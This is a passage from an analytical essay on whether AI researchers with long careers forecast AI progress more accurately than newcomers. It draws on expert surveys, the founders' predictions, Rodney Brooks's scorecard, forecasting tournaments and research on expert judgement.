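Even a clear gap between veterans and newcomers would be hard to interpret, because a single survey cannot separate experience from cohort. Adding more surveys introduces a third influence, the year in which people answer. Suppose the date that someone gives for HLMI depends on all three:

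Y = bE + cC + dP + constant

Here Y is the forecast date, E is years of experience, C is the year of entry into the field, and P is the year of the survey. Because P always equals C + E, adding 1 to both b and c and subtracting 1 from d leaves the forecasts unchanged. An analyst therefore cannot determine all three effects without a further assumption, no matter how many surveys are available.

Everyone in a single survey answers in the same year, so the analyst can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of when researchers entered the field. If senior researchers give later dates, experience might have made them more cautious, or each new generation might have arrived more optimistic than the last.

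Following the same people over time keeps their year of entry fixed. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match the answers of 49 of them. Taken together, these 49 people gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2062 when asked in 2016, and by 2076 when asked in 2019. The change was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that three more years of experience had made them more cautious.

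There is another reason to doubt it. Over the same period, the date given by fresh samples moved only from 2058 to 2060. The panel's shift measures b + d and the fresh samples' shift measures c + d, so subtracting one from the other gives another estimate of b − c, which is also what a single survey measures. The difference is 12 years over a little more than three years, or between three and four years for each additional year of experience. At that rate, someone with twenty years' more experience than a colleague would give a date around seventy years later, but the 2016 and 2019 regressions show no such gap.

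The most likely explanation is chance, though a change of definition may have contributed. The fresh 2019 sample estimated when machines would be able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while the panel used the stricter 2016 definition. The looser definition would tend to make the fresh sample's date earlier.

The panel was also asked about nearer milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. Those who were given fixed probabilities forecast longer timelines in 2019 than in 2016. But this question had changed too, from when a system could do the task to when someone would have done it and made it public, which comes later.

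Forecasts can depend heavily on the year of the survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the ESPAI's date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060. In the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved to 2047. A difference between a veteran's forecast from 2012 and a newcomer's from 2023 therefore probably reflects the survey year more than experience. A panel that covered those fourteen months would be far more informative than one that ended in 2019, because it could show whether veterans changed their forecasts as much as newcomers did.

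### Which senior researchers answer

Highly cited researchers responded to the 2023 survey at 69 percent of the average rate, but this probably had little effect on the overall forecast. If 200 of every 1,000 people invited were highly cited and the average response rate were 15 percent, about 21 of the 150 respondents would be highly cited. Their share would fall from 20 percent of invitees to 14 percent of respondents. Even if they expected waits 10 percent longer than everyone else did, restoring their share to 20 percent would lengthen the average wait by less than 1 percent.

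The shortage matters more for studying veterans, since there are fewer of them and those who reply may not be typical. The earlier surveys give mixed evidence on how serious this problem is. In 2016, respondents and non-respondents differed little in seniority or citations, but in 2019, respondents had lower scores on the h-index, which combines how much researchers publish with how often others cite their work.

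The 2023 participants who agreed to be thanked by name include prominent veterans such as Yoshua Bengio, Ronald Brachman and John Laird, who have each worked in AI for more than thirty years. But the organisers invite only people who published at a leading venue in the previous year. This excludes veterans who have moved into management, retired or begun publishing elsewhere, and nobody knows what dates they would give.

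### What well-known veterans say

Public statements show how much the forecasts of researchers with similarly long careers can differ. They can't replace a survey, because journalists choose whom to ask and tend to repeat the most striking answers.

Geoffrey Hinton, who began working on neural networks in the 1970s, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that he had once expected AGI to take 30 to 50 years. He now thought 5 to 20 years was a reasonable bet. In July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that his estimate had similarly shortened, from decades or even centuries to between a few years and a couple of decades.

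Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued in 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by making language models bigger. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, called such models a dead end in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that they do not learn from the results of their own actions. The same month, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who keeps a public score of his own predictions, argued in an essay that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands skilfully from the data that companies are collecting.

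All five have worked in AI since the 1980s or earlier, so career length cannot explain why they disagree. Their specialities may explain some of the disagreement. Hinton and Bengio are talking about AI in general, while Brooks is talking about robotic hands, which even the latest robots still struggle to use.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed a larger group, with 475 respondents, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76 percent of those who gave an opinion thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel that wrote the report, had told Hanson in 2015 that constraint reasoning had come 10 percent of the way in twenty years.

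The question was about a method, not a date, so this result doesn't show that experts expect slow progress, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. A researcher can believe that today's language models will never reach human level and still expect another approach to get there within fifteen years. Another may think that scaling would eventually work but that the money will run out first.

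## How accurate experienced researchers' forecasts have been

The field's founders expected thinking machines before 1980, but they had only a few years' experience of AI when they made their best-known forecasts. Veterans since then have predicted both too much progress and too little. The founders' errors therefore don't show that AI experts always expect too much too soon, as critics often claim, or that even a veteran who predicts slow progress is probably too optimistic.

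### The founders' forecasts

Herbert Simon gave the most famous predictions on 14 November 1957, in a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He wrote the speech with Allen Newell, and the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. Simon and Marvin Minsky of MIT later made broader forecasts.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
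|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition" | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will write music that critics find of real aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed; no agreed date since |
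| Simon and Newell, 1957: most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years | 1985 | Has not happened |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | about 1997 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970: a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1973–1978 | Missed |

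All seven were too early, most of them by decades. Simon and Newell expected chess to take ten years, and it took almost forty. They based their predictions on recent results and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", according to the extract in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. That speed was hard to judge in 1957. *Allen Newell* (1997), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, dates the start of Newell's work on simulating human thought to the autumn of 1955, so the two men had seen about two years of progress, including a program that proved theorems in logic. They expected the next ten years to go just as well.

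Their speech also made a much larger claim, with no date. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their prediction that "in a visible future" machines would handle any problem to which people had applied their minds. Four decades later, when a professor asked for the source of the chess prediction, Simon (1998) replied by email that anyone who wanted to understand the four predictions should read the whole article.

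The evidence for Minsky's two forecasts is weaker. The 1967 wording comes from AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI predictions, which attributes it to his textbook *Computation* and counts a generation as thirty years. The 1970 remark comes from a *LIFE* magazine article about a robot (Darrach, 1970), and Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. The two forecasts are also hard to reconcile, because the first put AI a generation away and the second, made only three years later, put it as little as three years away.

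None of these men had twenty years of experience in AI. The field got its name at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, so it was nine years old when Simon made his 1965 forecast and fourteen when Minsky spoke to Darrach. Minsky came closest to twenty years, since he had built a small learning machine as a student in 1951. The founders' mistakes are good evidence that brilliant people can misjudge a young field after some early successes, but poor evidence about people who have worked in it for two or three decades.

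### What other researchers expected in 1972

The founders were not typical of their own time either. In a 1972 survey, published in 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or close to AI when a computing system would show "intelligence at adult human level". According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), fewer than a third expected it by 1992, almost another third by 2022, and the rest later. The median answer was fifty years. AI Impacts points out that this conflicts with the common belief that early AI predictions were shockingly optimistic.

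The respondents who predicted 1992 were wrong. Those who predicted 2022 were probably wrong too, since few people would have called ChatGPT, released late that year, the equal of an adult. More than a third expected to wait longer than fifty years, and so far they have been right. Michie apparently had people choose from a few set periods, so some who chose "fifty years" might otherwise have said thirty-five or forty.

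His survey can't show whether experience made researchers more cautious, because AI Impacts doesn't break down the answers by career length, and hardly anyone in 1972 could have had a long career in AI. It does show that a researcher could see the same early programs as Minsky and expect a much longer wait.

### Forecasts by people with decades in the field

Testing the claim about veterans requires forecasts from people who already had at least twenty years in AI when they made them. Each forecast also needs a known outcome and a date or another clear way to fail. Famous examples from 2016 onwards are easy to find.

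Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for more than forty years when he told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later, programs could match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as looking for particular signs of disease in one kind of scan, but they could not do a radiologist's whole job. Hospitals still train radiologists ten years after the forecast. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. That narrower forecast was less wrong, but it would not justify his advice to stop training radiologists.

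Yann LeCun made the opposite mistake and underestimated language models. In a podcast interview in January 2022, after nearly forty years in the field, he said that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. Everyone knows this, he argued, but no text explains it. Within about a year, OpenAI's language models were answering his question correctly. LeCun could reply that a right answer doesn't prove that a model understands the physics, and that his example may have entered the training data once people started discussing it. Both points are reasonable, but he chose the test himself and predicted that models would fail it.

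#### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has kept a much more careful record. On 1 January 2018, after 42 years in AI and robotics, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them he said that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and in some he also gave a year by which it would have happened.

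In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up well but that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. He finds this a little ironic because he thinks many readers in 2018 took him for a pessimist. He expected that by 2025 people would be using conversational agents that remember long-term context, but he thinks language models still lack a proper memory of this kind. He also hoped that a laboratory would by now have demonstrated a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, but nobody has.

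His clearest mistake in the other direction was to predict that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. By the start of 2025, he was using a Waymo service in San Francisco that he said "looks and feels like this". It had arrived eight years early. He doesn't fully count it as a miss, because people at Waymo help the cars remotely when they get stuck. When a power cut darkened thousands of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at once that they blocked intersections. But the taxis have nobody at the wheel, which is what most readers in 2018 would have taken the prediction to mean.

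In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 post, Brooks settles seven more predictions ahead of their dates and leaves nineteen open. One was that fewer than fifty of the hundred biggest American cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

Brooks's record looks better than it would under a stricter scoring system. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated date, so he gets credit even if it never happens. Of his fourteen entries on robotics and AI, only five have a latest date, and three of those are about what academics or journalists would be saying. He acknowledges this, writing that he will probably get to mark two Mars predictions as "not wrong" although he now thinks they were wildly optimistic.

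He also scores himself, and at least one of his decisions is generous. He had predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling the prediction, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. The date fits very well, but language models are deep learning, on a larger scale than anyone had tried in 2018, and he had also expected the popular press to be announcing the end of the deep-learning era by 2020.

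He was still far more accurate than the executives he was arguing with. He lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars that business leaders had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. Most of those executives had products to sell, so their failed predictions are a better reason to ignore sales claims than to trust experienced researchers.

| Forecaster and date | Years in field | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
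|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | over 40 | Deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | True of some narrow tasks only | Too early |
| Brooks, 2018 | 42 | Driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2025, with remote help | Too late |
| Brooks, 2018 | 42 | Conversational agents with long-term context in use | 2025 | Fluent agents, but limited memory, according to Brooks | Too early |
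| Brooks, 2018 | 42 | A next big thing "beyond deep learning" | 2023–2027 | Language models in 2023 | Date right, description doubtful |
| Brooks, 2018 | 42 | Delivery robot for the last ten yards, in a laboratory | Not before 2025 | No convincing demonstration by mid-2026 | Not wrong, but he expected it sooner |
| LeCun, 2022 | nearly 40 | Models trained on text never learn that objects move with a table | Never | Models gave the right answer within about a year | Too pessimistic |

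The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, reports a better score than any of them. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. However, he graded them himself, and sceptical predictions are fairly safe over a single year. His first prediction for 2026 is that AGI will not arrive in that year or the next.

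#### Why these cases give no error rate

A table like this can't show how often veterans are too optimistic, because nobody knows how many forecasts they have made in total. People remember Hinton's remark because it was bold, he is famous, and it turned out to be wrong. Nobody quotes a radiology researcher who said in 2016 that computers would gradually become useful assistants, though that forecast was probably right.

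Overoptimism also looks more common than it is because forecasts that are too optimistic are proved wrong first. Suppose that in 1970 five researchers predicted human-level AI in ten years and five others predicted it in 130, and that it arrives in 2040. Both groups were wrong by sixty years, but a historian collecting failed predictions in 1990 would have found all five optimists and none of the pessimists. Similarly, a veteran researcher who expects AI in three centuries can't be proved too pessimistic until AI arrives.

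AI Impacts records a 2013 survey in which 29 leading AI researchers gave a median 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2022. It didn't arrive by then, which fits their forecast, but a single outcome can't show whether they were well calibrated.

### A database of published predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to go beyond anecdotes by using 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had found them by searching the literature. Of the 257, 95 were predictions of when AI with human-like abilities would arrive.

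Armstrong converted each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year with a 50 percent chance if the forecaster gave one, and the median for a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. He then sorted the forecasters into 62 experts and 33 non-experts, such as journalists and novelists.

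The experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. The most common forecast put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction, and was made by 21 of the 62 experts (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39 percent). A forecast in that range is near enough to be useful in the forecaster's career but too distant to be proved wrong soon.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

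They also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The time between making the prediction and the date it gave for AI was much like that in the rest of the database, for experts and non-experts alike. They concluded that newer predictions might well suffer from the same errors, and that experts added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive.

The first conclusion is a fair warning, but the second is too strong for such a small sample. With 62 experts and 33 non-experts, a difference of about twenty percentage points between the groups could go undetected. The groups were also similar only in how far ahead they looked, and Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that the experts could still be more accurate. Only predictions due by 2012 could count as failures, so the 15 failed predictions must be older or shorter-range than average. Many more have probably failed by now,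 since any forecast made in 2001 or earlier that looked up to 25 years ahead has reached its date.

The main limitation of Armstrong and Sotala's database for judging veterans is that it defines "expert" by occupation. The label covers people in software development as well as AI researchers, and a professor with thirty years' experience counts the same as someone who has just finished a PhD. Armstrong and Sotala used forecasters' ages only for the test about life expectancy and did not record their time in the field, so the database cannot show whether veterans did better or worse than other experts.

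### The 2016 milestones

The first ESPAI is a fairer test, because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as writing simple computer code or beating the best poker players. Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked which of these tasks AI could do by February 2023.

A task counts as feasible up to a year before a laboratory completes it, so Levermore subtracted a year from the six and a half since the survey and checked how likely the median respondent had thought each task was to be feasible after five and a half years. By his estimate, the respondents expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and 10 were. He admits that some of his decisions were debatable and puts the true number of feasible tasks between 7 and 15.

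This is a remarkably good result for people whose field had changed so much in the meantime. To measure accuracy task by task, Levermore used the Brier score:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave a task, o is 1 if the task became feasible and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of tasks. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers "50 percent" every time scores 0.25. The ESPAI respondents scored 0.21. If they had predicted waits one and a half times as long, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures), and if they had predicted waits shorter by the same factor, 0.29. Levermore takes this as a sign that their dates were neither too early nor too late on the whole.

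Someone who gave every task a 31 percent chance, the share of tasks that became feasible, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in 2016, so the respondents deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right, but their sense of which tasks would come first added little accuracy. The scoring is also rough because Levermore used only the survey's probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and usually rounded down, so moving a date by a few months can change a task's probability from 50 to 10 percent.

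The individual mistakes form a pattern. The median respondent gave seven tasks a chance of at least 50 percent but less than 90, and four of them had not happened. Three of those four were video games (StarCraft, Angry Birds, and Atari games after twenty minutes of training), and the other was folding laundry. Meanwhile, six tasks had become feasible although the median respondent considered each of them unlikely by then:

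- transcribing speech as well as people do
- writing good Python code
- answering open-ended questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- making a video from a photograph
- explaining concisely how the program plays a game.

So the same group, in the same survey, expected too much of game-playing programs and robots and too little of programs that handle language.

Levermore's cut-off date was just before OpenAI released GPT-4. In a note to the forum version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he acknowledges that the model seems to have been fully developed by then, but he counted only what laboratories had shown in public. Including GPT-4 would probably have added to the surprises in language. For instance, he had marked high-school essays as not yet feasible, and current models write those easily.

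He expected the evidence to roughly double within five years. By the summer of 2026, the respondents' 50 percent date had already passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. The remaining four include proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, for which the median date was 2066. If the proof that OpenAI credits to GPT-5.6 Sol holds up and others like it follow, that date will turn out to be decades too late. The respondents' overall balance may well not have lasted through the past three years, and a new scoring would show whether it has.

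The ESPAI asked respondents about their careers, but Levermore scored only the median answer to each question. Half the sample had been researchers for six years or less, so the result mostly describes people early in their careers.

### Forecasting tournaments and benchmark scores

Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected 12.7 percent, and that many considered anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50 percent.

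Sources disagree about whether experts predicted progress better than professional forecasters did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Steinhardt's own predictions, which drew on his knowledge of machine learning, were among the best calibrated, and the professional forecasters missed by the widest margin. Steinhardt is one researcher, and he was early in his career in 2021.

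#### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were domain experts, and others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Four AI results surprised both groups.

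| Result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

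The experts were clearly less wrong, but they too had given each of these results less than a 50% chance. If the four results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied a 1-in-500 chance of all four happening. They were not independent, because the same improvements in language models drove them all. Both groups' errors are therefore better described as underestimating one large development than as four separate mistakes.

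On questions about physical technology, the experts made the opposite error and were too optimistic. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the actual amount. The superforecasters were also too optimistic, but less so.

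Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own domain were about as accurate as superforecasters. Taken as individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The Institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare disasters that did not happen. On the AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts. The rules' overall success is therefore only weak support for Hanson's habit of extending the past into the future.

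The Institute found almost no relation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of any long-term risk, so these scores offer little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe. Its summary compares experts with superforecasters and the public, but doesn't separate experts by experience.

#### LiveCodeBench Pro

The Institute now runs a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030.

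In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts expected AI to take five years to reach a level of performance that it reached in weeks, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The paper places this result after the survey closed, so the experts had not overlooked a score that was already public.

However, a reader's comment on the article points out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five correct answers and 14 percent means about two. When the Institute asked its question, each of the four best models had solved just one problem, and together they had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would still solve five or more of the 15 about one time in twenty, and the chance would be higher if several such models took the test and only the best score counted. The experts almost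 certainly underestimated progress, but the estimate that they were off by five years depends on only three extra correct answers.

The panel's experts include economists and policy specialists, and the published result gives one median for all of them, so calling it a forecast by experienced AI researchers would also be wrong.

### Errors by period and type of claim

Critics who cite Simon and Minsky are talking about forecasts of general intelligence, and they are largely right about those. Every predicted date for human-level AI that has passed was too early, but this is unavoidable while human-level AI has not arrived, because any forecast that could prove too late has a date still in the future.

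Researchers' forecasts about the physical world have more often been too optimistic, and the evidence here is better because some of these forecasts could have proved either too early or too late. The ESPAI respondents expected a laundry-folding robot too soon. Brooks expected too much of delivery robots, despite a lifetime in robotics and a reputation for pessimism. Driverless taxis are the main exception, though they have expanded from city to city much more slowly than executives promised. Hinton's forecast belongs partly in this group, since a hospital has to change much more than its software before it can manage without radiologists.

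Benchmark forecasts since 2021, by contrast, have underestimated progress. A benchmark result requires only one laboratory to succeed once, on a task that is already defined. Forecasters who have watched new technology spread slowly through factories and hospitals may expect test scores to rise just as slowly, though the same limits don't apply. People who have watched test scores rise may likewise expect factories to adopt new technology faster than they do.

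| Period and evidence | Type of claim | Usual error | Did anyone compare forecasters by experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1970, founders | General intelligence and early milestones | Much too early | No, but all had under 20 years in AI |
| 1972, Michie's survey | General intelligence | Too early for most; over a third may be right | No |
| 1950–2012, Armstrong and Sotala's database | General intelligence | Too early in the 15 cases that had come due | No; age only, for one test |
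| 2016–2023, ESPAI milestones | Narrow tasks | Too late for language, too early for games and robots | No |
| 2018–2026, Brooks's scorecard | Mostly physical deployment | Slightly too early; driverless taxis too late | One person, with 42 years |
| 2022–2025, tournament | Benchmark scores | Too late | No |
| 2022–2024, tournament | Physical technology outside AI | Too early | No |
| 2025, LiveCodeBench Pro | Benchmark scores | Too late | No |

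The claim that long-experienced researchers have repeatedly overestimated near-term progress has little support. The early failed forecasts came from newcomers to a new field, the later ones by veterans include both overestimates and underestimates, and none of the systematic studies separates veterans from everyone else.

The ESPAI's organisers could fill this gap more cheaply than a new tournament could, by scoring each 2016 respondent's answers and comparing the results by seniority. They know how senior the respondents were, since they used that information in their regression, and the median respondent's predicted date has now arrived for most of the milestones. Each task went to only part of the sample and few respondents were veterans, so the comparison would be imprecise, but it would measure accuracy directly.

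## What long experience teaches a forecaster, and what it can hide

Nobody has yet checked whether AI forecasts are more accurate when they come from researchers with longer careers, so the case for trusting veterans depends on what a long career could have taught them. It has probably taught them a good deal about how research goes, but it is much less clear whether that helps them predict dates decades away.

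### Lessons from expert systems, driverless cars and the AI winters

The best-known expert system of the 1980s, XCON, checked and completed customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year, and other firms rushed to build similar systems. But engineers had to write and revise thousands of rules by hand, and a new rule could interfere with old ones. People who worked on such systems learned to ask whether any promising method would get harder to extend as it grew.

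That is still a good question, but the answer may be different now. So far, language models have improved as developers added data and computing power, without anyone writing in the extra knowledge rule by rule. Veterans learn more from the end of the expert-systems boom if they remember what caused it.

Experience can also teach how long it takes to turn a demonstration into something people can rely on. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98 percent of the 2,800 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. Researchers who followed the work for those twenty-five years know how much can remain to be done after a car can steer itself 98 percent of the way, whereas an onlooker in 1995 might have expected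 driverless cars within a few years.

Experienced researchers also have more past cases to draw on. Funding for AI fell sharply in the mid-1970s, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for a British research council, and again in the late 1980s. A researcher who lived through one of these "AI winters" knows that funding can disappear within a few years, while someone who joined in 2015 has only seen budgets grow. But two winters are very few cases to generalise from, and anyone can read about them, though it is harder to learn from books how convincing the optimists were at the time.

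The hardest lesson for forecasters to absorb seems to be that their own forecasts fail. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes how Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. AI researchers seldom have such figures on their own forecasts. Few of the engineers who expected driverless cars everywhere by 2020 probably kept a dated record of that prediction, as Rodney Brooks has done with his.

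### When experience becomes skill

Kahneman and Klein agreed that experience produces good judgement only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and people get long practice with quick, clear feedback. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, and Kahneman had studied confident professionals who were wrong. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise appears only under conditions like those Kahneman and Klein identified.

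Long experience alone does not make someone an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts.

An AI researcher's daily work meets both conditions fairly well. Someone who runs three experiments a week for 20 years sees about 3,000 results, most of them within days, and learns which ideas are likely to work. If she also forecasts the state of her field, over those 20 years she can check 20 one-year forecasts or four consecutive five-year forecasts, but only one 20-year forecast, which she made as a beginner.

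Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters, for instance, are better at predicting temperature than hail. Success at short-term tasks can make people confident about long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A researcher who is usually right about next week's experiment may feel just as sure about 2050, but neither she nor her listeners can tell from her confidence whether she can forecast that far ahead.

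Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Forecasts about research can be self-fulfilling in a similar way. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of simple neural networks in 1969, many researchers decided that the approach would not work and abandoned it. Progress was then slow for years, partly because so few people were working on it, and this seemed to prove them right. An optimistic forecast may likewise attract funding that helps it come true.

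Where cues are weak, simple formulas often do better than experts because they apply the same rule every time. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. But they say that a good formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. The studies are therefore weak grounds for preferring Robin Hanson's arithmetic to a researcher's guess at a date. Hanson has no agreed measure of the distance to human level, his formula has not predicted any subfield's arrival there, and a change of methods would undermine his assumption of a constant pace.

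### Tetlock's political experts

The most famous test of whether experience improves forecasts comes from politics. Over almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock questioned 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. The Journal of Accountancy puts the number of questions at 82,361, or about 290 per person. Tetlock reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes the study as the first large-scale exercise in geopolitical forecasting.

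*Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of the book, notes that the experts had 12 years of experience on average. They usually chose between three possible outcomes, and barely did better than someone who gave each a one-in-three chance. Berkeley undergraduates did worse. Experts with more years of experience were no more accurate than the others, and neither were those who worked on the topic in question. Their style of thinking did matter. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and qualify their conclusions, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea.

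(The Journal of Accountancy goes further and says that the more specialised forecasters were less accurate. Collins reports no difference. On either account, Tetlock's results give no reason to prefer the forecaster with the longer career.)

The comparison with undergraduates suggests that people learn something useful for forecasting in their first few years in a field, and that later years add little. A researcher with twenty-five years of experience may therefore have no advantage over one with eight, but the result does not imply that a first-year student of AI forecasts as well as a professor.

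Political forecasting may be harder than forecasting technology. Kahneman and Klein conclude from Tetlock's work that long-term political forecasts must fail because history depends on accidents. They suggest that nobody could have foreseen how the twentieth century would have gone if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. AI research has some trends, such as the growth of training compute, that are more regular than anything in the history of coups and revolutions. But people don't need a long career to read those trends off a chart, and the trends can break if governments restrict chips or investors lose patience.

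In another respect, AI forecasters are worse off than Tetlock's experts, who could learn from many elections and recessions. Nobody has built human-level AI, so nobody has seen what the ten years before it look like.

Forecasting skill is easier to detect when the answers come quickly. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 political events over two years, and found that some people were consistently more accurate than others. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, also argues against the popular conclusion that forecasting is pointless, noting that simple algorithms and more complex models both beat Tetlock's experts. Someone forecasting AI would therefore learn more from making and scoring many short-term forecasts than from waiting twenty years.

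### When the lessons go out of date

A researcher's sense of how fast AI advances comes from the methods and computers she worked with. In the ImageNet competition, where programs identify objects in photographs, the winning error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. Extending that trend would have predicted about 23 percent in 2012, but a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3 percent. The runner-up, which used the kind of methods most vision specialists had spent years learning, had 26.2 percent. The specialists' realistic sense of what their own methods could do was a poor guide to what the field could do.

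Age does not explain who saw this coming. Hinton was a veteran, and his two co-authors were his students.

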